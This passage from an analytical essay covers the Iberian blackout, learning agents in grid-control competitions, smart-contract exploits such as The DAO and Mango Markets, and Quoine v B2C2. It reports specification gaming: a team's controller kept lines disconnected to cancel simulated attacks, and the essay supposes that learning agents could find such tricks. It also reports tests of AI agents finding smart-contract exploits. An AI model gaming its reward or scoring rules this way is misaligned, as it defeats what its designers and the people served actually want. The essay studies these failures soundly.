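The blackout also revived a political argument over Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close its nuclear plants (Euronews, 2026). Renewables were providing 82% of generation just before the collapse. But the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) rejects the claims that there was too much renewable energy or too little inertia, the energy in heavy spinning generators that slows changes in frequency. The rules for how each plant should behave mattered more.

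### Local objectives and a shared one

No learning system caused the blackout. The devices followed fixed rules, had no aims beyond them and did not resist correction, so the case is not evidence of how trained systems behave. Nobody stood to gain by causing a collapse. Safety engineers such as Leveson would probably call the blackout a failure of requirements, which is a fair description.

The blackout is still a good example of misalignment, because a system made of many devices can fail the people it serves while each device does what its owner wants. An owner who sets a low trip limit protects expensive equipment and risks only some lost sales. The setting doesn't account for the harm to everyone else. A more capable device with the same objective might make things worse. If it could predict high voltage several seconds ahead, it would disconnect its plant earlier and could start the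 cascade sooner.

The fixed-ratio rule was a misspecification too. Absorbing reactive power in proportion to output was a proxy for helping to keep the voltage steady, and it stopped being a good proxy when output fell. Better sensors at the solar plants would not have helped, because the rule did not use the voltage they measured.

Nobody could have approved each trip, because most of the final collapse took about five seconds and a plant that waited for permission might have suffered serious damage. Voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above its nominal level for only 16 seconds, according to an extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a Spanish legal blog post. The European scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. Wiener had in mind machines like these, whose purpose has to be right before they start.

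People did have time to act earlier. Voltages began to vary significantly at 10:30, and the extra gas plant needed 90 minutes to start. If Red Eléctrica had ordered it to start at 10:30, it could have been running by noon. The need was harder to see then than in hindsight, because voltages were still within legal limits, and one more plant might not have been enough. Still, the timing suggests that people have to supervise such a grid mostly in advance, when they choose the settings and decide which plants to run.

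### Rule changes since the blackout

Spain changed its voltage-control procedure on 12 June 2025 to let renewable plants help control voltage. EPRI reported that Red Eléctrica planned to start using this capability in the last quarter of 2025. A solar plant under voltage control can absorb more reactive power when voltage rises, even if its output is falling, as long as it has capacity to spare. Red Eléctrica had also been running the grid with stricter safety margins since 30 April.

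The ENTSO-E panel also recommends that Spain keep its 400 kV network between 380 and 420 kV, that shunt reactors switch on automatically, and that operators check generators' trip settings. Emergency plans should respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as to falling frequency. These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor compliance. It also urges regulators to use incentives and penalties, because Spain's conventional plants already had a duty to control voltage and lost nothing when they neglected it.

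## Learning agents that operate power grids

The devices that disconnected power plants during the Iberian blackout followed fixed rules. Researchers also train software agents to choose their own actions on a grid. Every year from 2019 to 2023, they entered these agents in a competition called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), where each agent ran a simulated transmission network. A related competition, the AI4RealNet challenge, followed in 2026.

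### The task

The agent's main job is to stop power lines from overheating. Electricity spreads along every available path between power plants and customers, so nobody can simply send it down a chosen line. Engineers describe how hard a line is working by its loading:

loading = current ÷ the line's safe limit

In the AI4RealNet challenge, a line disconnects if its loading stays above 1 for more than three five-minute steps, or immediately if it exceeds 2. Suppose three identical lines each have a loading of 0.8 and one of them fails. The other two then also carry its current, and their loading rises to 1.2. Unless the agent relieves them, both will disconnect within about 20 minutes.

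*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenge's network, which has 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators. At each step the agent receives the network's layout, the loading of every line, the state of the generators, a one-hour forecast of demand and renewable output, and the times of planned outages. The simulator also includes an opponent that disconnects lines without warning.

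The agent can switch lines on or off, change how much the plants generate, curtail wind and solar power, or use storage. It can also rearrange a substation. Each substation has two busbars, which are heavy conductors that join lines and generators, and moving some connections from one busbar to the other changes the paths the electricity can take. This burns no extra fuel, but there are many arrangements to choose from. A substation with ten connections has 512 distinct arrangements, because half of the 2¹⁰ possibilities are mirror images of the others.

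A scenario lasts one simulated week, or 2,016 steps. It ends early, as a blackout, if the simulator can find no physically possible flow of power or if the generators can't carry out the changes asked of them and still match demand. The score is:

score = 0.8 × operating score + 0.2 × low-carbon score

The operating score and the low-carbon score each run from −100 to 100. Energy lost in the lines, the cost of adjusting plants and storage, and a charge for any blackout all lower the operating score. The blackout charge serves the same purpose as the value of lost load did in Texas. On this score, doing nothing earns 0 and an immediate blackout earns −100. The low-carbon score depends on how much of the available renewable energy the grid uses, so curtailment lowers it. An agent that gives up eight low-carbon points improves its overall score only if its operating score rises by more than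 two.

### How agents choose an action

Most agents do nothing while line loading is at a safe level. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trace this approach to a 2019 entry that acted only when line loading passed a warning level, and they report that every later solution has copied it. Their own threshold is 0.98. Waiting makes the learning problem much smaller and avoids needless switching, but the agent then starts work when a line is already close to its limit.

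The agent can then try out actions in a simulator before committing to one. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller does this in four steps:

1. It lists candidates, including substation arrangements that relieved stress in earlier simulations, a few lines it could open, and changes in generation that an optimiser has calculated.
2. It simulates each candidate for ten minutes, assuming that it takes no further action.
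3. It adds up a penalty for every overloaded line, plus smaller charges for curtailment and for changing generation.
4. It takes the cheapest candidate, provided that this beats doing nothing, and checks whether adding actions in other regions would help further.

The penalty for an overloaded line is:

penalty = 200 × w × (loading − 1)²

The weight w rises to 4 as the line gets closer to disconnecting. Because the excess is squared, the penalty for a loading of 1.2 is four times the penalty for a loading of 1.1 at the same w.

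Tree search looks further ahead. Zetto and colleagues adapted it from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. The search tries an action, simulates the grid until a line passes the threshold again, and tries another action from there. Many repetitions build up a tree of possible futures. At each branching point, the search follows the action with the highest value of:

Q + c × P × √N ÷ (1 + n)

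Q is the action's average reward so far, P is a neural network's prior estimate of how promising the action is, and n is the number of times the search has tried it. N is the total number of tries for all actions at that point, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and P is 0.5 for each of two actions. One has averaged 0.8 over nine tries, so its value is 0.95. The other is untried, with Q at zero, so its value is 1.5 and the search tries it next. In the basic version, the search ends after 250 simulations, or sooner if it finds enough actions that lead to a calm period. The network then trains on the action whose branch survived longest.

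### Results from 2026

Zetto and colleagues tested their agents on a small grid of 14 substations, where a full episode lasts 8,064 steps. PPO, in the table below, is a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a network to pick actions without searching ahead.

| Agent | Share of steps survived |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, changing generation | 20.7% |
| PPO, changing the network's layout | 40.3% |
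| PPO with a tuned reward and hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| Tree search, original reward | 92.8% |
| Tree search, survival reward | 98.4% |

The last gain came from a simpler reward of 1 for every step on which the grid is working and 0 for a failure. A composite reward that combined costs, overloads, spare capacity and distance from the normal layout did far worse, and its agents survived 4,484 steps on average (56%). Zetto and colleagues suggest that the extra terms created conflicting goals and steered the search away from survival.

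That explanation is plausible, but the test measured only survival, so a reward for survival had an advantage. Such a reward gives an agent no reason to save energy or to leave equipment alone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about which reward would suit a real grid.

The case for tree search is also less settled than the table suggests. In *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control*, Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer (2026) trained PPO agents on the same 14-substation grid and varied only how the software represented it. Their best version completed 96.7% of test episodes and survived 99.3% of the steps. The two studies used different sets of actions, so a one-point difference is too small to rank them. But tree search needed about 40 million training steps, compared with roughly 100,000 for the best PPO agent in Zetto and colleagues' comparison.

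Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller for the much larger AI4RealNet grid has no learned decision rule. It completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios, scored 64.39, and ranked among the top five entries on the evaluation leaderboard. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, well within the five-minute time steps.

They had tried adding learned parts in three places. A network that proposed extra actions did not detectably improve the score. One that ranked the candidates tied with the hand-written ranking, and one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. They limit this finding to the models they tested, but hand-written expert systems also took several top-three places in earlier competitions, and Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough. For this task, most of the useful knowledge seems to be in the simulator's physics,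 which an agent can consult instead of learning.

### Leaving lines broken on purpose

The clearest documented case of exploiting the competition's rules came from people rather than a learning agent. The simulated opponent attacks lines in three regions, but it cancels an attack if any line on that region's target list is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore had their controller keep one such line disconnected in each region.

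Over 764 practice runs, the deliberate disconnections cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised the number of completed scenarios from 679 to 706. However, the controller disconnects the lines whenever loading is low enough, without first simulating whether that is safe, and it failed 33 scenarios that it completed with the disconnections switched off.

On a real grid, this would usually be a bad defence. Spare lines allow a network to survive a failure, and a real attacker could choose another target, as Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out. The same flaw in the rules penalises good practice. A simple agent that only reconnected broken lines completed 92 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing, because each repair exposed the region to attack again.

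A learning agent could presumably find this trick too, much as the simulated cars in Tartu learned to drive around the end of a stop line. Neither of the year's studies of learning agents on the small grid reports such a case.

### What the score leaves out

In the simulator, the agent cannot cut off some customers and spare others. The scenario ends if the grid fails to supply everyone. The agent therefore never faces the hardest decision in Texas, which was whose power to cut and for how long, and it could earn a perfect score without any information about hospitals or cold homes.

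The score doesn't penalize switching, apart from any effect it has on losses. After changing a line or substation, the agent has to leave it alone for three steps, but it could still rearrange the same substation hundreds of times a week, and real switchgear wears out with use. The score also doesn't measure whether control room operators could follow the plan. If a controller rearranges substations in three regions at once and revises its plan five minutes later, an operator has little chance to spot a mistake. For this reason, Zetto and colleagues want future agents to explain their actions.

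The simulator also has omissions. The European expert panel attributed the Iberian blackout to excessive voltage, though Zetto and colleagues cite it as an example of the cascades that congested lines can cause. Their agents learned fastest when they received only line loadings, but an agent with only that information could not have detected the rising voltage in Spain. The collapse, from the first large disconnection to the end, would also have fitted inside one of the simulator's five-minute steps.

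Survival rates are hard to translate into reliability. Failing in 19 of 208 one-week scenarios would mean nearly five blackouts a year:

52 × 19 ÷ 208 ≈ 4.8

The scenarios are deliberately difficult, so this is not a forecast. Doing nothing led to a blackout in 80% of the practice runs, and real grids are not so fragile. To show with 95% confidence that a controller would cause less than one blackout in ten years, a developer would need about 1,560 simulated weeks without a failure, and those weeks would have to resemble the ones the grid will face. Running the simulations is much easier than knowing whether they include the conditions for another blackout like the one in Iberia.

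A controller can also score higher while completing fewer scenarios. In an earlier phase of the challenge, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completed 184 of 208 scenarios, fewer than in the final, but scored 72.93, more than eight points higher, and the team has not yet found out why.

### Safety checks and their limits

One way to make a learning agent safer is to build a limit into its training. Constrained learning looks for the agent with the best average reward among those that satisfy

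average cost ≤ d

where the cost might be hours of overload per week. The designer no longer has to guess how large a penalty will keep overloads rare, but has to choose d instead. The limit also normally applies to an average. If d is one hour a week, an agent that has no overloads for 99 weeks and 100 hours of them in the next week meets it exactly. Even that holds only for conditions like those in training.

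A check on each action is stricter because it can reject a bad action before it reaches the grid. The AI4RealNet results suggest how valuable this can be. The controller includes a published optimiser that adjusts generation and storage. When the optimiser ran the grid alone, it completed 70 of the 764 practice scenarios, fewer than doing nothing, mostly because its instructions became impossible for the generators to carry out. The controller simulates the optimiser's proposals before using them. In that role, the optimiser was the most valuable component tested, and removing it cut completions from 706 to 631.

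The check is only as reliable as the simulation, which covers the next ten minutes, or 40 when a line is already overloaded, and assumes that the forecast is right and that no line fails unexpectedly. A series of actions can pass every check and still leave no good options. In runs that ended because the generators could not comply, the generators had a median of 79 MW of room left to reduce their output, compared with 151 MW in completed runs. Krame Kadurha and colleagues added a rule to preserve that room, but its effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

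The model can also be out of date. The controller uses quick estimates of how power will redistribute when a line opens, and these depend on the network's current layout. On the competition's platform, a mismatch in the code caused the estimates to always use the layout from the start of the week, even after the controller had changed it. The full simulation still used the current layout, so it could catch bad proposals but not recover good ones that the estimates had wrongly ruled out.

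A stricter filter is not always safer. Zetto and colleagues compared agents that chose from 203 possible actions with agents that chose from 82 that had passed a tougher screen. The agents with the longer list learned faster and more steadily, probably because the tougher screen had removed unusual arrangements that can save a grid in an emergency.

### What utilities let AI decide

None of this software runs a large American grid. PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, DC, held a meeting on AI in October 2026. Its chief strategy officer wrote afterwards, "We’re not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). He sees uses for AI in forecasting, planning outages, training operators and judging the condition of transformers. The tool PJM already uses, built with Google's Tapestry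 project, reviews paperwork from companies that want to connect new power plants, checking, for example, whether an applicant has proved that it controls the site.

Using AI to help connect new plants and customers is popular elsewhere too. Duke Energy is using it to speed up parts of the process, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*. Walton (2026) reported in December, in *Machine Learning Curves*, that the Texas operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for the same purpose. Mistakes in this work can be expensive, but engineers have weeks or months to find them.

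The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to help manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). When a tool supports an operator, a person still makes the decision.

Wilden (2026) reported in October, in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, that utilities mostly use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and a lack of records are holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could determine afterwards what information an AI system had used, how it had acted and why. Without that record, an engineer investigating a bad decision can't tell whether the software had the wrong information or the wrong objective.

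On 17 September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered electricity, gas and water companies to list every use of AI within 60 days and disclose their policies for controlling it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The companies must also report twice a year and identify the type of model they use (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The regulator's concerns include invented output, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". Con Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and finding equipment problems early.

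This process starts with the companies' own descriptions of their systems, although the press has called it an audit. It should at least show whether any of the systems has moved from advice to control. The regulator's definition of AI covers both, since it includes software that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions.

On today's grids, fixed rules act without review, while learned systems mostly advise. This division is sensible, but advice can be misaligned too. If a developer trains a demand forecast to minimise its average error, an overestimate of 500 MW counts the same as an underestimate of 500 MW. The overestimate wastes some fuel, but on a very cold night the underestimate may leave the operator without enough plants running. A person who approves the resulting schedule may never notice that the forecast was trained to treat the two errors as equal.

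### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's preamble describes such components as protecting infrastructure or people directly without being necessary for the infrastructure to work. A tool that reads connection applications clearly doesn't fit this description. An agent that relieves overloaded lines is harder to classify, because it both runs the grid and protects it. But the Act's formal definition also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, which would probably include the agent.

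High-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs and human oversight, including a way to stop the system safely. The logs would help with the problem that Wilden's expert described, but being able to stop the system would help less in a collapse as fast as the Iberian one.

The Act also requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess how high-risk systems of many kinds might affect people's fundamental rights, including which groups the systems could harm. But it exempts critical infrastructure from this assessment, so it would not require a utility to examine in advance which neighbourhoods its software might leave without power.

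These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. On that timetable, a utility could put a learning controller into service during most of 2027 without meeting them. The Act also largely exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

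## Contracts that run as code: The DAO and Mango Markets

Lawyers and economists studied gaps in written instructions long before engineers wrote reward functions. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would specify what each party must do in every possible event. People fail to foresee some events and decide that others aren't worth the drafting time. They also leave out anything a court could not verify, such as how hard someone tried.

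*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the buyer doesn't expect to pay for rotten peas, and the seller doesn't expect to owe peas after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. If they end up in court, a judge can read both conditions into the agreement. Custom and good faith fill most other gaps without a judge.

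This makes short contracts sensible. Parties sometimes leave a term open on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or because they trust a court to decide once it has the facts.

### A reward function as an unfinished contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is also an incomplete contract, with gaps for much the same reasons as a legal one. Designers can't think of everything, engineering time is expensive, and nobody knows how to turn some aims into a signal a machine can learn from. They conclude that misspecification is routine and largely unavoidable.

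The difference lies in what happens at the gap. In an example they borrow from earlier AI safety research, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. One day a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over. A human worker on the same terms walks around it, because breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed. In effect, the worker and the robot maximise different sums:

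worker: pay for boxes − expected cost of breaking unwritten rules

robot: reward for boxes

If the detour costs the worker $2 in pay and breaking the vase would cost $50, the worker takes the detour. The robot would gain nothing from the detour and would lose by taking it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that writing the missing rules into the robot won't work, because the right answer depends on the setting. The boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, or the vase might be sacred. The two researchers want machines to learn to predict what a community would condemn. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to language models. A model trained to be helpful and harmless may still suggest an evening at a bar in a place that prohibits alcohol.

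The analogy explains well why gaps exist, but it is weaker on motives. A worker has private interests and may cheat, whereas a machine has only the goal its designers gave it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a conflict of interest reappears as soon as the stated reward differs from what people want. They are right, but the usual remedies don't carry over, because fines and shame have no effect on a machine unless somebody builds them into its reward. Courts also fill gaps after the event, which works for a contract to sell peas but is too late for a pedestrian hit by a car.

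In contract theory, the economists Holmström and Milgrom showed that strong rewards for a measurable task draw effort away from tasks that nobody can measure, so it may be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than a bonus for test scores. By the same logic, a designer who can't reliably reward considerate driving may need to weaken the reward for speed.

Smart contracts are a harder case than either the worker or the robot, because the program follows its instructions as literally as the robot does and its users are as self-interested as any worker.

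### How a smart contract executes

The pea sale could run as a smart contract. The buyer deposits $200 in digital currency, and the program pays the seller when a warehouse scale reports 100 pounds. It will also pay for rotten peas unless someone has added a test for rot and a device to perform it. The program receives information about the outside world only through data feeds like the one from the scale, which are known as oracles.

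A blockchain is a ledger that thousands of computers keep in identical copies. A user runs a smart contract by sending a signed transaction. Computers called validators group transactions into blocks, about one every 12 seconds on Ethereum, the largest network for smart contracts. Every computer then runs the same program on the same inputs and must reach the same balances. A transaction takes effect completely or not at all.

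Switching off one computer doesn't stop the program, because the others keep running it. Nobody can edit the program after publication unless its developers built in a way to do so. A judge can order a person to return money, but that person may be anonymous, and a court order has no effect on the program. Reversing a completed payment on the ledger itself requires most of the people who run the network to adopt a different version of the ledger.

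### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In spring 2016 investors sent it about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth around $150 million. They received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund, and anyone who disagreed with the majority could leave with their share. The DAO's website explained all this in plain language, but its terms said that the code prevailed over any explanation. Most investors had presumably read only the explanation.

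The flaw was in the procedure investors used to leave. The program sent the money before recording the withdrawal, so a recipient that was itself a program could request payment again before the record changed. An investor with a share of 10 ether who made five requests, each before the previous one had finished, would receive 50 ether, because the recorded balance was still 10 at every check.

On 17 June 2016 someone used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, into a separate fund. An open letter then appeared, supposedly from the attacker, though nobody has verified who wrote it. The writer argued that the code was the agreement and allowed these withdrawals, so the ether belonged to the person who had made them. The DAO's own terms gave this argument some support.

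The code also blocked withdrawals from a new fund for several weeks, which gave people time to act. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. Meanwhile, Ethereum's users argued about whether to rewrite the ledger. They held an informal vote weighted by holdings, but the owners of only around 5.5% of all ether took part. About 87% of the weighted vote favoured rewriting the ledger, so those who voted yes held less than 5% of the currency.

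The decision belonged to the people who ran the network's computers. On 20 July most of them switched to a version of the ledger that moved The DAO's ether to a new contract, where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and continued the old ledger as a separate network, Ethereum Classic, where the attacker still had the coins.

In effect, Ethereum's users did what a court would have done and added an implied term that nobody may withdraw more than their share. But they had no procedure, no right of appeal and no rule for the next case. The DAO also held roughly a seventh of all ether, which gave many people a reason to rescue it. Smaller victims can seldom expect a rescue, though DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* notes that Gnosis Chain, a smaller network, changed its ledger to recover $9 million lost in a hack.

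### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform built from smart contracts. It let users borrow against whatever their accounts were worth at current market prices:

borrowing limit = lending share × value of the account

In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg opened two accounts on Mango Markets and used them to take both sides of a large bet on MNGO, the platform's own token. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges, whose prices Mango Markets used to value the token. As the price rose sharply, one account showed a large profit. Eisenberg used that profit as security to borrow about $110 million of other users' deposits.

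In a hypothetical example, a trader who bets on 100 million tokens at 4 cents each has a paper profit of $46 million when the price reaches 50 cents. If the platform lends 80% of that profit, the trader can withdraw $36.8 million. Once the buying stops and the price falls back to 4 cents, the profit disappears, and the platform has an unpaid loan with almost no collateral to seize.

Unlike the price in the Aave liquidations, Mango's price was accurate, since people were paying it for a short time. The fault lay in the rule, which used the latest price as a proxy for what the security would fetch if the platform had to sell it. That proxy works only while no borrower can move the price, so the rule was misspecified. A more precise price feed would not have helped, but a slower one might have. If the price stays at 50 cents for one hour in a day and at 4 cents for the other 23, the daily average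 is about 5.9 cents, and the trader's paper profit is $1.9 million instead of $46 million. But a platform using daily averages would also be slow to react to a real crash.

Eisenberg called his actions a legal trading strategy. Mango's token holders voted for a deal in which he returned about $67 million and kept the rest, and they agreed not to file a criminal complaint. Prosecutors, who were not a party to the deal, still charged him.

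### Venue and false statements

A New York jury convicted Eisenberg on three charges in 2024. On 23 May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three for two unrelated reasons.

| Charge | Judge's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Commodities fraud | Conviction vacated | Wrong venue |
| Commodities manipulation | Conviction vacated | Wrong venue |
| Wire fraud | Acquittal | No proof of a false statement |

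Venue concerns where the government may hold a trial. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) reports that prosecutors had not sufficiently linked Eisenberg's trading to New York. The venue ruling didn't make the trading lawful. It left the Justice Department to decide whether to prosecute those two charges again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

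Only the wire fraud ruling bears on whether code is the whole agreement. Wire fraud requires a false statement that matters to the victim, and Subramanian found none, partly because the platform was "permissionless and automatic". It had no terms of service and required no promise to repay. The button was labelled "borrow", but he thought it might as well have been labelled "access collateral". Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral either, because the platform measured it itself.

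In an appeal brief filed on 22 December 2025, prosecutors argued that the plain meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also cited instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep their accounts above a minimum level of health until they repaid. They compared Mango's program to the software banks use to approve loans, because people controlled the program and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

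The user guide is the prosecutors' best evidence, since courts normally use such outside documents to interpret an undefined word like "borrow". Eisenberg's side can fairly answer that the program seized the collateral when a Mango account became unhealthy, and that some ordinary loans also let a borrower forfeit the collateral instead of repaying. The main complaint is that he made the collateral look valuable by manipulating its price, which the manipulation charge describes much better than the wire fraud charge does.

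WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that what a platform's code permits can help define what its users should expect of each other. But the judge assessed Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, and did not treat what the code permitted as relevant to them.

The appeal was still pending in early 2026. Another New York judge relied on similar reasoning that November, which suggests the appeals court had not reversed the ruling by then.

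### A rule or a price?

The November case concerned two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who made about $25 million in 12 seconds in April 2023. They targeted trading bots that scan Ethereum for pending purchases and try to profit by buying first. DL News' *Court dispatch* describes how the brothers, who ran validators, offered the bots a bait transaction. They then used an invalid signature to make software called MEV-Boost reveal the unfinished block, and replaced their own purchase with a sale.

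Ethereum automatically penalised them for the invalid signature. At a hearing, Judge Jessica Clarke asked whether this penalty worked like a rule. The defence called it a "disincentive". Penalties in reward functions are ambiguous in the same way. Gigaflow's penalty for running a red light was in effect only a disincentive, because running the light could still earn a higher total reward if it stayed red for long enough.

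Prosecutors had evidence of the designers' intent, which was missing in Eisenberg's case. MEV-Boost's specifications stated that it was meant to stop validators from modifying blocks, and its developers fixed the bug within 24 hours. Clarke still acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026, after an earlier jury had failed to agree. *Code is Law* (Toon, 2026) reports her view that they may have frustrated the spirit of the design without misrepresenting anything. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She said she was not deciding whether the brothers had behaved morally or committed some other crime.

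Other charges can succeed where wire fraud fails. In October 2026 a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a consultant of fraud and money laundering for taking more than $53 million from Uranium Finance, a smart-contract exchange, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. The central charge was computer fraud. In July, Law360's *No Hack Involved In Alleged $53M Crypto Heist, Judge Hears* reported his lawyers' argument that he did nothing malicious with the exchange's code. They later argued that the exchange had suffered no damage. American courts have not adopted the principle that code is law, though two judges have found that exploiting a program isn't wire fraud if nobody lied.

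### Code as the whole agreement

The main argument for treating code as the entire contract is predictability. Anyone can inspect the program in advance, and it applies the same rules to everyone. No judge can favour one side or find an unwritten duty afterwards. Coin Center, a think tank that supports cryptocurrency, worried that the brothers' prosecution would let the government impose its own code of conduct on validators. That objection is serious when the penalty is prison, because people should be able to know what is criminal before they act.

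The predictability of a contract written as code is worth less when few people can work out what the code will do. The DAO's own developers did not know what their program would do, so its investors could hardly have consented to it. Enforcing code literally also favours whoever studies it longest, usually at the expense of people who relied on the description. And a program locks bias in more than it removes it, because its programmers decide beforehand whose losses count.

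Defenders could reply that users can price the risk. Suppose a lending pool has a 2% chance each year of losing everything to a flaw. To earn an expected 5%, depositors would need to charge about 7.1%:

1.05 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.071

Some people would happily accept that to avoid ever dealing with a court. But they would have to know that the chance was 2%, which is hard to know because the dangerous flaws are the ones nobody has found yet.

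Code works well as the whole agreement between professionals who wrote it together, tested it and chose to exclude everything else, but it is a poor default for the public. A reasonable middle course is to let the code decide ordinary cases and allow a court to order repayment when someone knowingly uses a flaw to take other people's deposits. This need not involve criminal law. In the civil case *Quoine v B2C2*, Singapore's courts had to apply the law of mistake to automated trades.

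### Putting supervision back in

Many developers now build some human control into their contracts. The simplest form is a pause function, which lets the holders of certain keys freeze the program. Mango's operators stopped their platform, but only after Eisenberg had borrowed the money. No person could have reacted in time to an attack like the brothers', which took 12 seconds. An automatic limit, such as a cap on hourly withdrawals, works faster. If a pool holds $100 million and at most 2% can leave each hour, an attacker needs many hours to empty it, but honest users trying to withdraw in a panic also have to wait.

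A pause also gives someone the power to lock up everyone's money, and a thief who obtains the keys gets that power too. Developers often require several people to sign, for instance any four out of seven. This makes theft harder but slows the response to an emergency, because four people have to be reached before anything can be done.

Upgradeable contracts go further. Users send requests to a fixed program, which passes them to a second program that the developers can replace. The developers can then repair a flaw without moving anyone's deposits, but users have to trust whoever controls the replacement, and smart contracts were supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary. Some projects announce each change two days before it takes effect, so that users who dislike it can leave. The delay also gives attackers time to study the repair and exploit the flaw before the change takes effect.

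Votes can control upgrades instead, but someone can buy the votes. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough money to hold a majority of votes in Beanstalk, a lending project, for the length of a single transaction. The attacker used those votes to approve a transfer of the project's funds and immediately repaid the loan, all within the project's rules.

Arbitration gives a coded contract someone to fill its gaps, as the pea contract had. A program could hold the buyer's $200 until any two of the buyer, the seller and the arbitrator sign to release it. The buyer and seller sign if the peas are good, and if the peas are rotten, the arbitrator reviews the evidence and sides with the buyer or the seller. This suits a sale between two known parties, but the arbitrator's fee might exceed $200, and the money stays locked up during the dispute. Arbitration is much harder to apply to a lending pool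 with thousands of anonymous users, where a loan has to go through in seconds.

### AI systems that search for flaws

Finding a flaw like The DAO's used to take a skilled person. In December 2025 researchers working with Anthropic published tests of AI agents on 405 contracts that attackers had exploited since 2020. In simulation, the agents collectively produced working attacks on about half of them. The success rate partly measures memory, because the models may have read about the older attacks during training.

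A second test avoided that problem. The researchers gave two models 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. The models found two new ones, worth $3,694 in total to an attacker, and running one of the models cost $3,476. That is a tiny profit, and two flaws are too few to estimate a rate with any confidence. But the cost comes to only about $1.22 per contract, or $1,738 per flaw. An attacker breaks even when

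chance of a flaw × money it exposes = cost of the search

If searching became ten times cheaper, flaws worth as little as $174 would cover the cost of the search. These models are a year old, so the danger is probably greater than the published costs suggest.

Developers can use the same tools, and before publication they have the advantage because they need to check only their own contract and can still correct it. After publication, attackers have the advantage if the contract has no pause or upgrade function. A developer who finds a flaw in such a contract can warn its users to withdraw, but attackers can also learn from the warning which contract to examine.

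## Contracts made by programs and AI agents

Two programs can make a disastrous contract even when nobody sets out to exploit them, as people did in The DAO and Mango Markets cases. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which concerned trades between programs at about 250 times the market price.

### Thirteen trades on 19 April 2017

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. Market-makers keep an exchange supplied with offers to buy and sell, and Quoine's own program did about 98% of the market-making on its exchange, using prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the program. The program could no longer get outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the old orders ran out.

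Quoine also lent to traders. Two of its customers had borrowed ether, and its software kept checking whether they could repay it:

paper loss = ether borrowed × (current cost of buying back one ether − opening price)

The software used the orders on one exchange as a proxy for the market price, but this proxy failed when the orders ran out. Suppose a trader borrows 100 ether at an opening price of 0.04 bitcoin each. If the only ether left on the exchange costs 10 bitcoin each, the software calculates a loss of 996 bitcoin, even if ether still costs 0.04 everywhere else. On 19 April it wrongly flagged the two customers as at risk of default and began buying ether for them at the best price available.

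B2C2, an English trading company, had a program that normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. The program needed a starting price to run, so its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback of 10 bitcoin per ether. When the exchange had almost no orders left, the program offered ether at that price, and Quoine's software accepted.

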